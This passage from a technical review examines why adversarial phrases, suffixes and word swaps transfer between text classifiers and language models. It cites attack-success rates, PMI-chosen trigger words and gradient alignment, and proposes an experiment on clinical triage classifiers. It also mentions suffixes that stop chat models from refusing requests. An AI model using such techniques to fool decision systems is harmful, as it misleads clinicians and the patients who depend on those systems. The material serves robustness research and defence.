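The success of commands is surprising because Liu and colleagues found that fixed commands never changed Jev's correct answers. The most likely reason they worked is that JevAdvBench adapts the wording to each question. Even so, a successful command or argument typically needed only 24 queries.

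The two models differed more in how confident their wrong answers were than in how often the attacks succeeded. The attacks flipped 51% of Decider-4B's correct decisions and 42% of Kev-4B's. On questions that each model had first answered correctly and confidently, 33% of attacks on Decider-4B produced a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.8, compared with only 2.5% of attacks on Kev-4B. Software that sends uncertain cases to a person would therefore catch most of Kev-4B's errors but miss many of Decider-4B's.

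### Raw and label-checked rates

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *DecisionRobust* how much transfer rates depend on checking the labels. They built 10,093 altered inputs on Jev and tested them on five other decision models. Two language models then answered each altered question without seeing the correct answer. The checked rate counts an attack only if both language models still gave the original answer.

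Seven of the eight text-editing methods replace or rewrite characters, words or sentences. The table gives the raw rate, then the checked rate, for three ordinary classification tasks. An item counts as flipped if any method applied to it succeeded.

| Model | Film-review sentiment | Spam messages | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (source) | 93.9% / 73.5% | 81.2% / 64.6% | 60.0% / 25.0% |
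| KEV | 70.2% / 34.0% | 23.7% / 18.4% | 54.4% / 19.3% |
| AutoTrust | 75.5% / 24.5% | 32.7% / 16.3% | 50.8% / 16.9% |
| OpenJEV | 64.6% / 16.7% | 22.4% / 10.2% | 50.0% / 15.0% |
| Bosun | 68.1% / 31.9% | 56.1% / 43.9% | 56.0% / 36.0% |
| Liquid D1 | 77.6% / 38.8% | 27.1% / 16.7% | 51.7% / 20.0% |

On film reviews, most attacks on Jev appear to work on other models too if we use the raw rates, but the checked rates are between a sixth and two fifths. Each rate is based on at most 50 reviews, so AutoTrust's 24.5% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 38%, and the ranking of the targets is unreliable.

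The check removed about a fifth of the successes on Jev but between half and three quarters of those on the other models. One explanation is that many of the edits changed the review's meaning, in which case every competent model should change its answer. But an edit that preserves the meaning and fools many models may also fool the two models doing the checking, and the check would then discard the attacks that transfer best. The raw rates are therefore probably too high and the checked rates possibly too low, and only human readers could determine by how much.

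One edit that passed both the check and a human review changes "god awful" to "god aiful" in a negative review. Jev, KEV, Bosun and Liquid D1 switched to "positive", while AutoTrust and OpenJEV did not.

StressTest is the only method that adds text, appending a distracting suffix from a fixed list. It never succeeded against Jev on film reviews. Across all the benchmark's tasks, counting only label-checked texts, it flipped 6% of Jev's decisions and 2% to 11% of the other models', compared with 48% to 87% for irrelevant background in JevAdvBench. The tasks differ, but the attacks in JevAdvBench were also more elaborate. StressTest used about a dozen queries per text to choose from its list, whereas JevAdvBench wrote new passages for each question, aimed them at a particular wrong answer, and allowed up to 96 queries. How well added text transfers seems to depend heavily on how carefully the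 attacker tailors it.

Lan and colleagues preferred attacks that had fooled several of the six models for the final version of their benchmark. All 24 models not used in the selection were also less accurate on the resulting 141 altered texts. The accuracy of OpenAI's decision service, for example, fell from 91% to 78%. This selection is useful for comparing models, but it overstates how often an ordinary attack transfers.

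### Missing clinical measurements

None of these transfer experiments used patient records. DecisionRobust draws on 16 groups of sources, none of them specifically medical. One is MMLU, a general knowledge test that includes some medical subjects, but the results are not broken down by subject. JevAdvBench describes its eight domains as web-facing, and its main results have no medical category.

A transfer matrix for clinical text classifiers is still missing. It would test one universal phrase from each source model on the same notes across all target models. The closest studies each cover only part of this. Fatehi and colleagues added universal phrases to real pathology reports but tested a single network. Luna's sentences were tested on many models, but they were different for each abstract. Finlayson and colleagues measured transfer between medical models, but with images.

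A useful matrix would include models trained on different hospitals' notes, because an insurer and a doctor's office are unlikely to share training data. It would show rates for all notes as well as for those that fooled the source model. The experimenters would repeat every test with neutral text and vary where the phrase goes, because a target model's input limit could cut it off. Clinicians would have to relabel the altered notes, since the same phrase might also fool language models used as checkers.

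## Why the same phrase works on different models

Two classifiers may fail on the same phrase because they learned from similar text, started from the same pretrained model, or acquired the same response to a certain form of question. The phrase may also have changed the correct label, in which case neither classifier has failed. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and few experiments separate them, but they lead to different predictions about which models the same phrase will flip.

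### The same words go with the same labels

If notes that mention a "refill" are mostly non-urgent at one hospital, they probably are at another too. Any classifier trained on either hospital's notes, whatever its design, will then treat the word as evidence that a note is non-urgent.

The three-word phrase from the bag-of-words example lowered every score by 2.3. Suppose a second hospital trains its own model of the same kind.

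| | Weight in the first model | Weight in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| First added word | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Second added word | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Third added word | −0.6 | 0 |
| Whole phrase | −2.3 | −1.7 |

The third word might be the name of a clinic that exists only at the first hospital, so the second model gives it no weight. The whole phrase then lowers an urgent note's margin on the second model by 1.7. A note with a margin of 1.5 drops to −0.2 and flips, while a note with a margin of 2.4 drops to 0.7 and keeps its label. The transfer rate is the share of correctly labelled urgent notes whose margin on the second model is below 1.7. A phrase can therefore transfer badly because the second model gives its words less weight or just because that model's margins are larger, and only the weights reflect what the two models have learned in common.

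Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a word goes with a label in the training text:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) ÷ (p(word) × p(label)) ]

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 notes, half of them urgent, "refill" occurs in 200, of which 180 are non-urgent. If the word had nothing to do with urgency, about 100 of the 200 would be non-urgent. The ratio of 180 to 100 is 1.8, and its natural logarithm, 0.59, is the word's PMI with the label "non-urgent". For "urgent", the ratio is 0.2 and the PMI is −1.61. A word that occurs in only two notes, both non-urgent, would get a PMI of 0.69, higher than that of "refill", on almost no evidence. To prevent this, Wallace and colleagues added 100 to every count.

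Wallace and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to measure how strongly the words from their gradient search on sentence pairs were associated with each label. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with "contradiction" of any word in the collection. All ten words they list for pushing answers towards "contradiction" were above the 97th percentile, as were eight of the ten for "neutral". Only five of the ten for "entailment" reached or nearly reached that level, and "conspicuous" was at the 22nd percentile, but attacks towards "entailment" mostly failed. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and one fixed word can't create that overlap for every pair.

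An attacker can also use these statistics to choose words. When Wallace and colleagues took words with the highest PMI for "contradiction" ("no", "tv" and "naked") and put each in front of the second sentence, one model's accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 89% to between 1% and 4%. An association with "contradiction" may explain why the randomly sampled word "zombie" did so much damage in a later study, since "zombies" is at the 98.5th percentile for that label.

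Yuan and colleagues made a similar comparison with word replacement rules. Across their 63 classifiers, rules based only on PMI averaged an ASR of 40% on news stories and 79% on film reviews. Rules that also used the scores of six models reached 69% and 88%. Word counts therefore explain much of the success on film reviews but clearly less of it on news. One of the model-derived rules changes "web" to "network" in positive reviews. In the training reviews, "web" seems to occur only in positive texts and "network" only in negative ones. Every model trained on those reviews could learn this accidental pattern.

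Word counts do much worse at explaining phrases in which order matters. Wallace and colleagues repeated their analysis on the models that answer questions by picking words out of a paragraph, measuring which words tend to occur within four places of the answer. As expected, "because" ranked highest for "why" questions. But a phrase that worked for "who" questions contained "how", which never occurs just before the answer to such a question. Phrases assembled from high-PMI words succeeded on at most 26% of "who" questions and none of the "why" questions, while phrases found by search succeeded on 34% and 32%. Shuffling the words of the searched "why" phrase cut its success from 32% to an average of 2%, although shuffling did much less harm to the "who" phrase. Word counts contain no information about order, so they can't explain the drop for the "why" phrase.

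If word–label statistics are the main cause, transfer should depend more on the training notes than on the model's architecture. More phrases should transfer between a convolutional network and a BERT-type model trained on one hospital's notes than between two BERT-type models trained at hospitals where different words are associated with urgency. A phrase built using pointwise mutual information (PMI) alone should also work nearly as well as one found by gradient search.

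### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a more general account, based on images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With the two labels written as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

the average of y × f(x) is above zero

over ordinary inputs. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has changed every input, within set limits, to make y × f(x) as small as possible. Features that are useful but not robustly useful are the fragile ones. Ordinary training rewards accuracy only, so a model will use them like any others.

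The number of times "refill" occurs in a note is a fragile feature in this sense, because it predicts the label on ordinary notes and anyone writing the note can easily change it. Word–label statistics are therefore a special case of the theory, which also allows for word order and combinations of words.

To test whether fragile features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image very slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabeled the image as that class. To a person, the results look like ordinary images with wrong labels. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

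| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same wrong label for a whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If every dog in the training data is labeled "cat", a network that learns from ears and tails will call real dogs cats. The network in the last row still classified 43.7% of the untouched images correctly, while guessing would score 10% because CIFAR-10 has ten classes. The invisible alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of each class.

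Ilyas and colleagues argue that transfer follows from this, because two networks trained on similar images will probably learn similar fragile features. As evidence, they trained five architectures on images altered against one network. The first network's adversarial images most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from the altered images. This is only a correlation across five architectures. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a counterexample from the researcher Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial images that don't transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Those images fit their account of transfer, but show that a model can also have weaknesses unrelated to useful features.

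The claim that people cannot perceive such features may be wrong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the label a computer would give to adversarial images, and their accuracy was well above chance for most of the images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival theory, that adversarial examples result from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions to keep them apart.

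### Gradients that point the same way

If two models rely on similar features, a change that increases one model's error should also increase the other's. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) express this as a formula. Let g be the gradient of the target model's loss and ĝ the gradient of the source model's loss on the same input.

1. A small change δ to the input raises the target's loss by about δ · g.
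2. An attacker who has only the source model chooses the change of length ε that raises the source's loss most. That change points along the source's gradient, so δ = ε × ĝ ÷ ‖ĝ‖, where ‖ĝ‖ is the gradient's length.
3. Putting this δ into the first expression gives the increase on the target:

ε × (ĝ · g) ÷ ‖ĝ‖ = ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients.

With a step of 1, a target gradient of length 2 and a cosine of 0.3, the loss rises by 1 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. An attacker with full access to the target would step along the target's gradient, where the cosine is 1, and raise the loss by 2.0, so the transferred attack is 30% as strong. A cosine of 0.3, an angle of about 73 degrees, would still be strong evidence that the models have something in common, because two random directions in 300 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.1 of zero.

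Only the length of the target's gradient remains, because the source's cancels out. A target with a large gradient is therefore easier to fool, whichever source model the phrase was built on, just as a target with small margins was in the bag-of-words example.

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on handwritten digits and on Android malware. The malware test is more like adding an adversarial phrase, because the attacker could only add features to a malicious program, such as an unused permission. Removing any might stop the program from working. In both tests, transferred attacks came closer to the strength of direct ones when the two models' gradients were better aligned. On the digits, source models trained on a fifth of the available data were about as effective as those trained on all of it, and simpler models generally made better sources. Random forests were much harder to fool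 with added malware features than with altered digits, because a few additions rarely affect every tree. This may partly explain why a random forest also resisted word changes in the test on lung complaints.

All of this evidence on alignment is correlational, because the researchers didn't change the alignment of two models while keeping everything else the same. Alignment also measures how similar the gradients are without explaining why they agree. And the formula assumes small steps, whereas adding a word is a jump. This causes no error in a bag-of-words model, because the scores are linear. The attacker there is limited by the number of words rather than the length of a step, and the margin falls by the sum of the target's weights for the chosen words, which was 1.7 in the example.

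Models that perform the same task can have quite different weaknesses. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran a basic gradient attack on one convolutional network and tested the resulting images on seven other standard models. The attack succeeded 18–37% of the time on three other convolutional networks but only 8–16% on four transformers, the family of designs to which BERT belongs. An attack that builds up momentum from step to step succeeded 15–28% of the time on the transformers, and also averaging the gradient over nearby images raised this to 32–55%. The basic attack had evidently exploited quirks of the source network and missed weaknesses that the models shared.

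Something similar happened with text. Deleting words from one of Wallace and colleagues' phrases for "where" questions made it less effective on the source model, but raised its success on a model that used ELMo from 31% to 51%. (They chose the deletions by querying the ELMo model, so this was not a zero-query attack.)

The relabelling experiment could also be done with clinical text. Researchers would add a phrase to each note, give the note the label the source model then predicts, train a new classifier on these notes and test it on unaltered ones. The phrase would have to differ from note to note, because the new classifier could learn to recognise a single universal phrase. The new classifier should do better than chance only if the phrases exploit useful features rather than quirks of the source model.

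### Shared pretraining and tokenisers

Most developers of BERT-type classifiers download one of a small number of public models and fine-tune it, so two hospitals that have never shared clinical notes may start from identical weights. If fine-tuning leaves much of the original model unchanged, an added word will affect both classifiers in similar ways. A shared tokeniser also helps, because it splits the added word into the same pieces for both.

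The best evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues, who found that differences in how models split up text reduced transfer more than differences in any other feature they varied. Their results for ELMo suggest that pretraining matters too. News stories altered to fool one ELMo-based classifier also fooled other ELMo-based classifiers 68% of the time, compared with 38–41% for word-based classifiers and 22% for BERT-type models. However, the ELMo-based classifiers also processed words and characters the same way, so the effects of pretraining and text processing are hard to separate.

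Sharing a simple list of word vectors had a smaller effect in that study. Classifiers with GloVe vectors misclassified 50% of the stories altered to fool other GloVe classifiers, and 39–44% of those altered to fool word-based classifiers with different vectors. The effect was larger when Li and colleagues added phrases to Yelp reviews, using classifiers whose vectors stayed fixed during training.

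A shared training history can also make each model fragile by itself. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten language models to detect hate speech, political bias or gender bias. They trained each model on 600 examples of the task, either directly or after training it on 12,000 examples of a related task. The extra training raised the average attack success rate of two replacement attacks in 25 of 30 combinations of model and task. For basic BERT on gender bias, the rate rose from 44% to 56%, although accuracy on unaltered text improved by a point. Turbal and colleagues attacked every model directly and did not test transfer. But their result means that two classifiers with the same extra training might fail on the same phrase because each fails on many phrases, and an experimenter could mistake this for a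 shared weakness.

Transfer doesn't require shared pretraining. The suffix that Soor and colleagues built on Qwen also worked on two language models from other developers. Wallace and colleagues' question-answering phrases worked, usually at lower rates, on models with different word vectors and ways of splitting text.

If pretraining matters most, two classifiers fine-tuned from the same public model on different hospitals' notes should share more adversarial phrases than two classifiers trained on the same notes from different starting models. If word–label statistics matter most, the two trained on the same notes should share more.

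### Label words and question forms

Prompted language models share much of their public training text, which includes many quizzes, forms and tables where an answer follows a question. A fragment that names a label or resembles a question could therefore affect many of these models in the same way, even if none of them was trained on clinical notes.

The suffixes against Jev fit this description well. They almost never worked after Liu and colleagues deleted the label word, deleted "question", or shuffled the order. This is causal evidence about Jev, but not evidence that the suffixes transfer to other models.

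Wallace and colleagues found an older parallel in question-answering models. Their phrase for "where" questions surrounded a planted answer, "new york", with words like "where". Replacing the answer with "los angeles" changed the success rate only from 47% to 49%, so success depended mostly on the surrounding words. When they cut every question down to its first word, such as "when?", the phrases succeeded on all the "who", "when" and "where" questions. The models were largely matching a type of question to a type of answer, and this tendency carried over in part to three other models. Those models had all been trained on the same collection of questions, though, so the tendency may have come from that collection.

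Label words are not essential either, since a suffix that Soor and colleagues built without them still lowered the accuracy of all three language models. Suffixes that flipped Jev's yes-or-no answers failed when the same model had to choose between two options, so responses to question forms may also be too specific to carry over between models. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, suffixes that stop chat models from refusing requests. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, they report that transfer correlates strongly with how far a suffix shifts a model's internal state away from a direction associated with refusal.

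A simple test would be to rename the labels. A suffix that depends on the words "yes" and "no" should weaken when the developer asks for "A" or "B" instead, and it should have little effect on a fine-tuned classifier that receives no question. A phrase that exploits the association between "refill" and non-urgent notes should still work with the new labels.

### The same inference, or a changed label

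The truthful sentences that Luna wrote for medical abstracts work differently from a string of odd tokens. A sentence that casts doubt on a study's main comparison gives the reader a reason to change the answer, and language models may respond to it in the same way because they draw the same inference. If that inference is mistaken, the models share a weakness, but if it is sound, the sentence has changed the correct answer, and its success on ten models shows only that they understood it. The existing results, including the matched controls, fit both possibilities.

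Transfer can look much stronger than it is when some edits change the correct label. Suppose a set of edits flips the source model's classification of 400 notes. In 100 of them the edit changed the correct label, and in the other 300 it exploited a weakness in the model. A competent second model should change its answer on all of the first 100, and it might also fail on 30 of the other 300.

| | Flipped on the source | Also flipped on the target | Transfer rate |
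|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 400 | 130 | 33% |
| Edits that kept the correct label | 300 | 30 | 10% |

Checking the labels removes a quarter of the successes on the source model but more than three quarters of those on the target model. The same may have happened with the film-review edits that Lan and colleagues built on Jev.

Adding "sad", "scared" or "championship" to the start of the second sentence in each pair moved 94–98% of entailment pairs to "neutral" in one of Wallace and colleagues' models. As with "spaghetti", the new answer is arguably correct, so some of the most successful transfer on record may not involve any model error.

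A change in the correct label can't explain every flip, since "zoning tapping fiennes" gives no reason to think a film is bad. Researchers could have people relabel the altered texts and also compare results across models. If the added text changes the correct label, more capable models should agree on the new label more often, whereas errors caused by accidents of the training data should become rarer as models improve.

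### Which explanation fits which case

| Case | Explanations that fit | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Breast" added to pathology reports | Word–label statistics | A test on a second network |
| "Nobody" added to sentence pairs | Word–label statistics, or a changed label | Labels from people who read the altered pairs |
| "Zoning tapping fiennes" added to film reviews | Word–label statistics or another fragile feature | The PMI of the three words |
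| Synonym swaps tried on 63 classifiers | Word–label statistics, tokenisers and pretraining | Models trained on different collections |
| Qwen's suffix on two other language models | Similar pretraining text, or a push towards one default answer | A count of the answers each model gave |
| Suffixes against Jev | Label words and question forms | A test on a second model |
| Luna's sentences in medical abstracts | A shared inference, or a changed label | Labels from clinicians who read the altered abstracts |

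Only Yuan and colleagues' synonym-swap experiments tested transfer while deliberately changing the models. The team changed one model feature at a time, so their results come closest to causal evidence about transfer between text classifiers. The PMI rankings and gradient measurements show what correlates with a successful attack, and the tests on Jev and Luna show what makes a phrase work on one model. Even the study of 63 classifiers did not test the effect of training data, because all the models for each task learned from the same texts.

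### An experiment on clinical classifiers

A version of that study with clinical notes could also vary the training data. It would need equal numbers of notes from two hospitals, with the same share of urgent cases from each. One group of clinicians should label all the notes under one set of rules, or differences in labelling will look like differences in the notes.

| What varies | First setting | Second setting |
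|---|---|---|
| Training notes | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| Pretraining text | General web text | Medical text |
| Architecture | Transformer | Convolutional network |

This gives eight combinations. Training three copies of each from different random starting weights would produce 24 models. They should all use the same tokeniser at first, and a smaller follow-up could vary it. The researchers would have to pretrain the networks themselves, because public models usually differ in several respects at once. Small networks would keep the cost down.

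For every model, the researchers would run the same gradient search several times, with the same list of forbidden medical words and the same mixture of notes from both hospitals. They would then try each phrase on all the other models, using about 1,000 fresh urgent notes and counting only those that the target had labelled correctly. As in Yuan and colleagues' study, the baseline is how often a phrase built on the target's twin succeeds, where the twin differs from the target only in its starting weights. These invented figures show what the results for one target might look like.

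| How the source differs from the target | Notes flipped | Drop from the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 30% | – |
| Training notes | 12% | 18 points |
| Pretraining text | 24% | 6 points |
| Architecture | 20% | 10 points |

The training notes matter most here, which would favour word–label statistics as the explanation. If the largest drop came from the pretraining text, shared pretraining would explain it better. Testing a phrase built from PMI alone, using only one hospital's notes, would show how much the gradient search adds. Neutral text of the same length would show whether any added text can flip the target's label, and a shuffled copy of each phrase would show whether word order matters.

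Gradient alignment is harder to test because models with different word vectors have no common set of dimensions in which to compare gradients. The researchers could instead add 2,000 ordinary words, one at a time, to the same 200 notes and record how much each word changes the margin on average. The correlation between two models' lists would measure their alignment. For a bag-of-words model, the list is just its weights. If this correlation predicts transfer even among pairs of models that differ in the same way, the case for shared features becomes much stronger.

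A hospital that lacks the resources to test 24 models could test a few well-chosen ones. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, suggest choosing at least one source model that is very similar to the target and one that is very different. They measure similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how closely two networks agree about which inputs are alike. For image networks, they propose cut-offs of roughly 0.55 for similar models and 0.35 for different ones. They report no experiments of their own, and clinical text classifiers would probably need different cut-offs.

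The altered notes that clinicians relabel should include plenty that flipped on several models, because those are the likeliest to have a changed label.

Commercial language models would need a separate test because their developers rarely disclose the training text. Outsiders can't vary that text, but they can still rename the labels, reword the question and try the same suffix on models from several developers.

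The experiment would also show what a hospital most needs to keep confidential. If the training notes matter most, the hospital most needs to protect the labelled notes and any word counts derived from them. If pretraining matters most, even the name of the public model the hospital started from would help an attacker.
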